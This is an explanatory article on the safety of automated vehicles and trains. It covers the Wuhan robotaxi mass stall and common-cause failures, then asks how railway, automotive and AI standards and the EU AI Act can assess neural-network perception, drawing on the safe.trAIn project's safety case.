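The largest known case of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. At about 8:57 p.m., police began receiving calls that robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's ride-hailing service, had stopped on main roads and elevated highways (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that people were stuck for nearly two hours.

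Police reported no injuries. 김 (2026) writes in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* that other vehicles reportedly rear-ended stopped cars and that the emergency-call function failed in some of them.

The likely cause is a lost connection. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered each car's minimal-risk stop. Police have confirmed only a system failure. Apollo Go resumed service in some outer districts in August, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company still hadn't published the cause.

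In a smaller case on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and road closures after San Francisco's fireworks trapped around a dozen Waymo cars without any fault occurring. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some stood so long that their batteries ran flat, which would have kept them there even if the road had cleared.

Chance alone can't explain events on the scale of Wuhan. Suppose each of 100 cars stops once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, and blocks the road for ten minutes. On average, 0.017 cars are stationary at any moment, and the probability that five or more are stationary at once is about 1 in 100 billion. When 100 cars stop in the same evening, they must share a cause, such as a failed cloud service, a software update, a map error or a power cut.

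This is the common-cause problem again, but with right-side failures. Each car may respond correctly to the fault, but harm results because many cars respond at once. A safety case that considers one car at a time can rate the stop acceptable and still overlook the blocked fire engine.

Railways have a similar problem on lines where trains receive their movement authorities by radio, because a network failure can eventually stop every train in the area. But each train already has permission to travel a certain distance, so it may not have to stop as soon as the link fails, and the signalling protects it once it has stopped. A robotaxi could also keep going after losing its connection if its on-board computer and perception were good enough to finish the trip, or at least reach the roadside, without help.

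The remote centre also needs protection from whatever disables the cars. In the Reuters report, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Koopman argues in the same report that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. An operator could test part of this in a simulation that cuts the power and the phone network across a whole district at once. The test would have to measure how many cars block a road and for how long, and check whether an ambulance can still get through.

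## What standards and law require of learned perception

Regulators can demand proof of a safe fallback only if someone has defined what counts as proof. An independent assessor examines the safety case for a driverless train. Railway standards set out what to look for in most of the equipment, but not yet how to judge whether a neural network perceives well enough.

### What railway standards can already govern

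Take a train with two learned detectors, a voter and a connection to the brakes.

| Part | Question for the assessor | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter | Is the output restrictive whenever the channels disagree? | EN 50129, and EN 50716 for the software |
| Brake command | Does the train brake if the power or the message fails? | EN 50129, and EN 50159 for the messages |
| Power supplies and processor boards | Does the system stay safe after any single random fault? | EN 50129 |
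| Program that runs the network | Does it carry out the calculation correctly? | EN 50716 |
| Trained weights | Does the result match what is on the track? | no railway standard |

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, appeared in November 2023 and replaced separate standards for signalling software and for software on board trains. Its annex on machine learning treats the design of a network and of its training algorithm as ordinary software engineering, so the standard applies in full to both. It also applies to the underlying platform software.

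Good work on the first four rows doesn't improve the last one. Thomas and Conrad find the same division in a detector's requirements. Engineers can trace the generic requirements to the computing platform in the usual way. Most of the requirements, however, describe what the detector must perceive, and these exist only implicitly, in the images that engineers choose for training and testing.

### Traceability, coverage and review

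Thomas and Conrad take over three obstacles that Dmitriev and colleagues had identified for aircraft software.

The first is traceability. Suppose an interlocking must clear the signal for the branch only if the "reverse" contact is closed and the "normal" contact is open. A designer assigns this requirement to a component, a programmer writes a line of code for it and a tester writes a test, all under the same reference number, so a missing line shows up in the records. EN 50716 makes traceability mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4 and highly recommends it at the two lower levels. A neural network has no such line for the requirement "report every person between the rails". Training adjusts millions of weights together, and a single weight may contribute to recognising people, cars and sleepers, so an engineer has nothing to attach the reference number to.

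The second obstacle is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. EN 50716 requires a measured figure at every SIL. In a program that sets a signal to red if a section is occupied and to green otherwise, a single test runs only one of the two branches, and the coverage figure shows that the other is untested. A neural network's program does much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one randomly chosen picture can run nearly all of the code without showing whether the network recognises a fallen tree.

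Networks contain something like branches, because many of their units output zero whenever their input is negative. But 1,000 such units have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of on and off, which is too many to test. Researchers have proposed measures based on which units become active, though Thomas and Conrad report that none is universally accepted. EN 50716 would allow a different measure if a developer could justify it, so the obstacle is the lack of a meaningful measure.

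Third, reviewers can't read the model. A reviewer of interlocking code can notice that it never checks one track section, but a file of weights is a long list of numbers such as 0.0137 and −0.482. Static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it, can find unreachable code or variables used before they are set, but only in the software around the weights. Tests on labelled images can replace some of this review and analysis, so Thomas and Conrad consider the verification objectives at least partly achievable.

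Changes cause trouble for the same reasons. For each change, EN 50716 requires a detailed specification, an analysis of its effect on the whole system, and as much repeated validation and testing as the integrity level demands. The developer may limit the repetition to the changed or affected components. A programmer who corrects one route check can usually show which functions depend on it. But if a team retrains a network with more pictures of people carrying umbrellas, every weight may change, and the specification of the change is a new list of numbers. To be cautious, the team must assume that the whole network is affected, including its output for images without umbrellas.

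As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, into very small parts. Each part, such as "adult standing between the rails, 100 to 200 metres ahead, at dusk, in dry weather", would have its own requirement, training images and tests. This would link requirements to data, but linking data to weights would still depend on methods for explaining networks. It would not help with structural code coverage. The number of parts could also become unmanageable, because the possible combinations of conditions multiply quickly.

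Thomas and Conrad expect a single network with such measures to reach something like Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, or perhaps an initial SIL. Most safety-critical uses need a higher level, so checkers, dissimilar channels and monitors would have to provide the additional integrity.

### Not recommended, but not forbidden

EN 50716's table of software architecture techniques gives no recommendation for or against "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" at Basic Integrity. From SIL 1 to SIL 4, it rates the technique NR, "positively Not Recommended".

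A developer may still use a technique with this rating after recording the reasons in the quality assurance plan. The standard lists approved combinations of techniques, and if a developer uses one of them, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the developer has applied it correctly. With any other combination, the developer must justify the choice, and the assessor may accept or reject the justification. A company that puts a neural network in a SIL 2 function therefore risks learning at the end of the project that its reasons weren't good enough.

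Annex C, which is informative, gives the background to the rating. It lists four challenges that it calls hard, because nobody can yet be confident that existing techniques, or those in development, will solve them:

- The training data must be complete enough that a situation missing from it is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service.
- Engineers can't analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much their tests cover and can't fill the gaps with static analysis.
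- A network is useful because it generalises to cases nobody specified, but this makes it difficult to check that it has learned the right function.
- A small change in an image can completely change the result, because the network has learned statistical correlations instead of causes.

The coming amendment won't change the rating. CENELEC circulated the draft for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June, and publication is planned for April 2027. According to its foreword, the draft introduces no new technical requirements. It clarifies that the table applies to functions that run in service. The table doesn't directly apply to support tools, such as a language model that an engineer uses to draft test cases. Much of the new guidance concerns such tools.

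The draft retains the four challenges. The working group chose not to relax the rating because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage, so EN 50716 has little to refer to. However, the annex no longer states that only industries without rigorous software verification are building machine learning into their products and processes.

### What other documents add

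ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. If low sun dazzles a camera and the car fails to detect a pedestrian, every component may be working as designed. ISO 21448 classes the low sun as a triggering condition and the camera's inability to cope with it as a functional insufficiency.

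ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They search for the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. This search can make it less plausible that many remain, but it can't show that none do.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the standard's four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase supplies evidence for an assurance argument. The paper also notes that the standard's main limit for an assessor is that it doesn't specify the safety requirements the AI must fulfil. A team that follows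 every phase must still decide for itself, for example, how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

ANSI/UL 4600, the American standard that Gleirscher and colleagues used for their freight train, covers the whole autonomous product. Its central requirement is a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the detector finds people lying between the rails at 90 metres. An assessor could ask whether the tests included rain, dark clothing and people partly behind a mast. The standard lists many topics that the developer must either address or give reasons for leaving out. It prescribes no technology and sets no pass mark. It also requires indicators that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the product is in service.

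ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II doesn't fully fit them, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also considers how a system uses AI, so the same network needs much less scrutiny as a development tool than inside a safety function. Given the four hard challenges in EN 50716, an obstacle detector that has to work alone probably belongs in Class III. A more limited network with a strong checker might qualify for Class II.

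| Document | Scope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 50716 | railway software | in use since 2023, amendment planned for April 2027 |
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles, hazards without faults | international standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | publicly available specification since December 2024, a step below a full standard |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | autonomous products | third edition, 2023 |
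| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | technical report since January 2024, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | successor to TR 5469, meant to add requirements | still a draft in 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | AI in aviation | due at the end of 2024, still unreleased in January 2025 |

Thomas and Conrad, who give the dates for the aviation standard, describe cars and aviation as further ahead than railways and expect the railway sector to adapt approaches from both in the coming years. Railways can mostly borrow a way to organise a safety argument. None of these documents contains a test that a neural network could pass to qualify for a SIL.

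### The safe.trAIn safety case

safe.trAIn is the most thorough attempt so far to build such an argument for a railway. The German project ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote talk, states the difficulty on one of his slides. Railway law asks for safety functions with integrity levels, while machine learning supplies metrics and thresholds, and he asks, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?"

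The project's safety case has five pillars: suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system reaches its results, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. Zeller expects the pillars to compensate for one another's weaknesses. The proposed architecture has two detectors that use lidar, one with AI and one without, and a further neural network that detects people and large objects in camera images. The system combines their results with a map.

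For its argument about the networks, the project listed 22 AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. According to *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, the team breaks each concern down until it is specific to the train, then writes a requirement that the evidence either meets or doesn't. For example, "lack of robustness" might become a required level of performance in fog. If no number is suitable, the team can instead require several independent experts to approve a decision.

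The right threshold is hard to set. One of the project's networks marks the pixels that belong to the track. A common score for this task is the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark, divided by the number that either marks. Suppose the true track covers 10,000 pixels and the network finds 9,600 of them with no false ones. The score is a high 0.96, but distant track takes up so few pixels that the missing 400 could be everything beyond 200 metres, where a fast train most needs the information. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* warns that fixed thresholds can create false confidence in this way, and leaves the decision to a team of safety, AI and railway experts.

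For 17 of the 22 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name existing methods, tests or documents that can provide the evidence. For instance, training curves can reveal overfitting, reviews can justify design choices, and trials in shadow mode can expose problems with real operating data. They leave four other concerns open and rule out the last, concept drift, because the things a train has to detect will hardly change during its lifetime.

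| Concern | What was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic data | a demonstration that the gap between artificial and real images is small enough |
| Corner cases | methods to find rare cases and prove good performance on them, and a reliable detector for unfamiliar scenes |
| Uncertainty | not addressed in the project |
| Data drift | methods exist in the literature, but the project hadn't applied them to the train |

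Counting concerns makes the result look better than it is, because the open ones are especially important for a detector. Pictures of people in front of moving trains are rare, so developers depend on artificial ones. An average can also hide failures in rare cases. Suppose one obstacle in 200 is a person lying between the rails, and the network misses every such person but detects everything else. It would miss only 0.5 percent of obstacles and meet the project's target of 1 percent.

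Zeller's talk seems to report more progress on two of these points. It describes a monitor for unfamiliar objects, which correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, and says the handling of uncertainty is partly implemented. The two accounts are compatible, because working on some examples doesn't show that the monitor is reliable. The signal box counted as unfamiliar because the ODD in that test didn't include it, and beside a real railway such an omission would cause repeated false alarms.

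*VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the electrical engineering association VDE, records that the project initiated two German specifications, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terminology and 99004 on the operational design domain (ODD). Both should make safety cases easier to compare, but they don't settle how good a detector has to be. Zeller's slides still list the lack of a railway safety standard for AI-based perception among the open challenges.

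### The EU AI Act and railway products

Those slides also list the EU's AI Act, with the label "high-risk application". That classification is correct for a mainline train, but most of the duties that normally follow from it don't apply directly.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. The list includes Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system, which excludes metros and trams, so a mainline train's obstacle detector can be high-risk. But the directive is in Section B of the list, along with the laws on cars and aircraft, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from almost the whole Act, including the duties on manufacturers.

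The requirements are instead meant to apply through railway law. Article 106 of the Act amends Directive 2016/797 so that the Commission must take them into account when it adopts new rules under the directive for AI safety components. They include requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The wording "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom in how it adapts them to trains. Until it does so, a manufacturer of an obstacle detector has to satisfy railway law, which has its own assessment bodies and method for judging risk.

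The maker of a train's obstacle detector therefore gains no new set of direct duties when the Act's high-risk rules take effect. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include safety components in the management of road traffic, but not of rail traffic.

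EN 50716 is more closely linked to railway law, because an annex relates it to the essential requirements of Directive 2016/797. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a product made to it meets the requirements it covers. This is the easiest way to show compliance, and it becomes harder when a product uses a technique the standard rates "not recommended", even though the technique is lawful.

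### UN rules for automated driving

International rules for road vehicles specify the fallback itself. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The first version took effect in 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

When such a system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A severe failure can start the manoeuvre immediately, and if a collision is imminent, the system may brake much harder.

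At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. The fallback therefore needs perception to keep working for more than half a kilometre after the takeover request. This is reasonable if the reason for the request is the end of the motorway, which can be predicted, but much less reassuring if the reason is that perception has become unreliable.

A wider UN regulation is meant to cover automated vehicles, including driverless ones. The responsible working party approved a draft in January 2026, and its parent forum was due to vote on it in June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and in-service reporting. A vehicle that can't continue, and has nobody on board to take over, must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Like Regulation No. 157, the draft sets requirements for the vehicle's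 behaviour and lets the manufacturer choose the technology, so neither specifies how to prove that a network perceives well enough.

### Extending the railway standards or adding a safety case

Some engineers would like EN 50716 to cover learned perception in full. Railways would then have one system of integrity levels, one set of assessors and a predictable route to approval. A single framework would also reduce the risk of a gap between two arguments, as in Hong Kong, where the documents for the backup computer left out the conflict zones and nobody tested the zones. The text is compatible with this approach, since under Annex C the established techniques should stay in place, with additions for the training process and the trained software.

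The rule on approved combinations is a good reason to wait before adding methods for neural networks to the standard. If a future edition included, say, a particular coverage measure in an approved combination, assessors would have to accept the measure as valid and could object only to poor execution. This works for techniques with decades of use behind them. But a newer measure may turn out to have little to do with missed obstacles, and the rule would prevent assessors from raising that objection, which is the most important one.

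A separate safety case for perception, in the style of UL 4600, lets each developer argue from the evidence for a particular train and line, and state openly which concerns remain unresolved. But the outcome depends heavily on judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a safety case that Borg and colleagues published for a car's pedestrian detector. It covers only very restricted conditions, yet the argument is huge, and Zeller and Schnitzer find it unclear whether it is complete or detailed enough. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about such a document, so a manufacturer would have trouble predicting the result.

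In the short term, the better option is to apply EN 50129 and EN 50716 to everything in the first four rows of the opening table and make a separate safety case for the trained weights. Both parts must use the same few explicit figures, such as the share of obstacles the detector may miss, the range at which it must find them and the weather in which those figures hold. If safe.trAIn's four open concerns mean that a developer can support these figures only below 40 km/h and in daylight, the rest of the system can enforce that limit, because engineers can trace, test and review a maximum speed like any other requirement.
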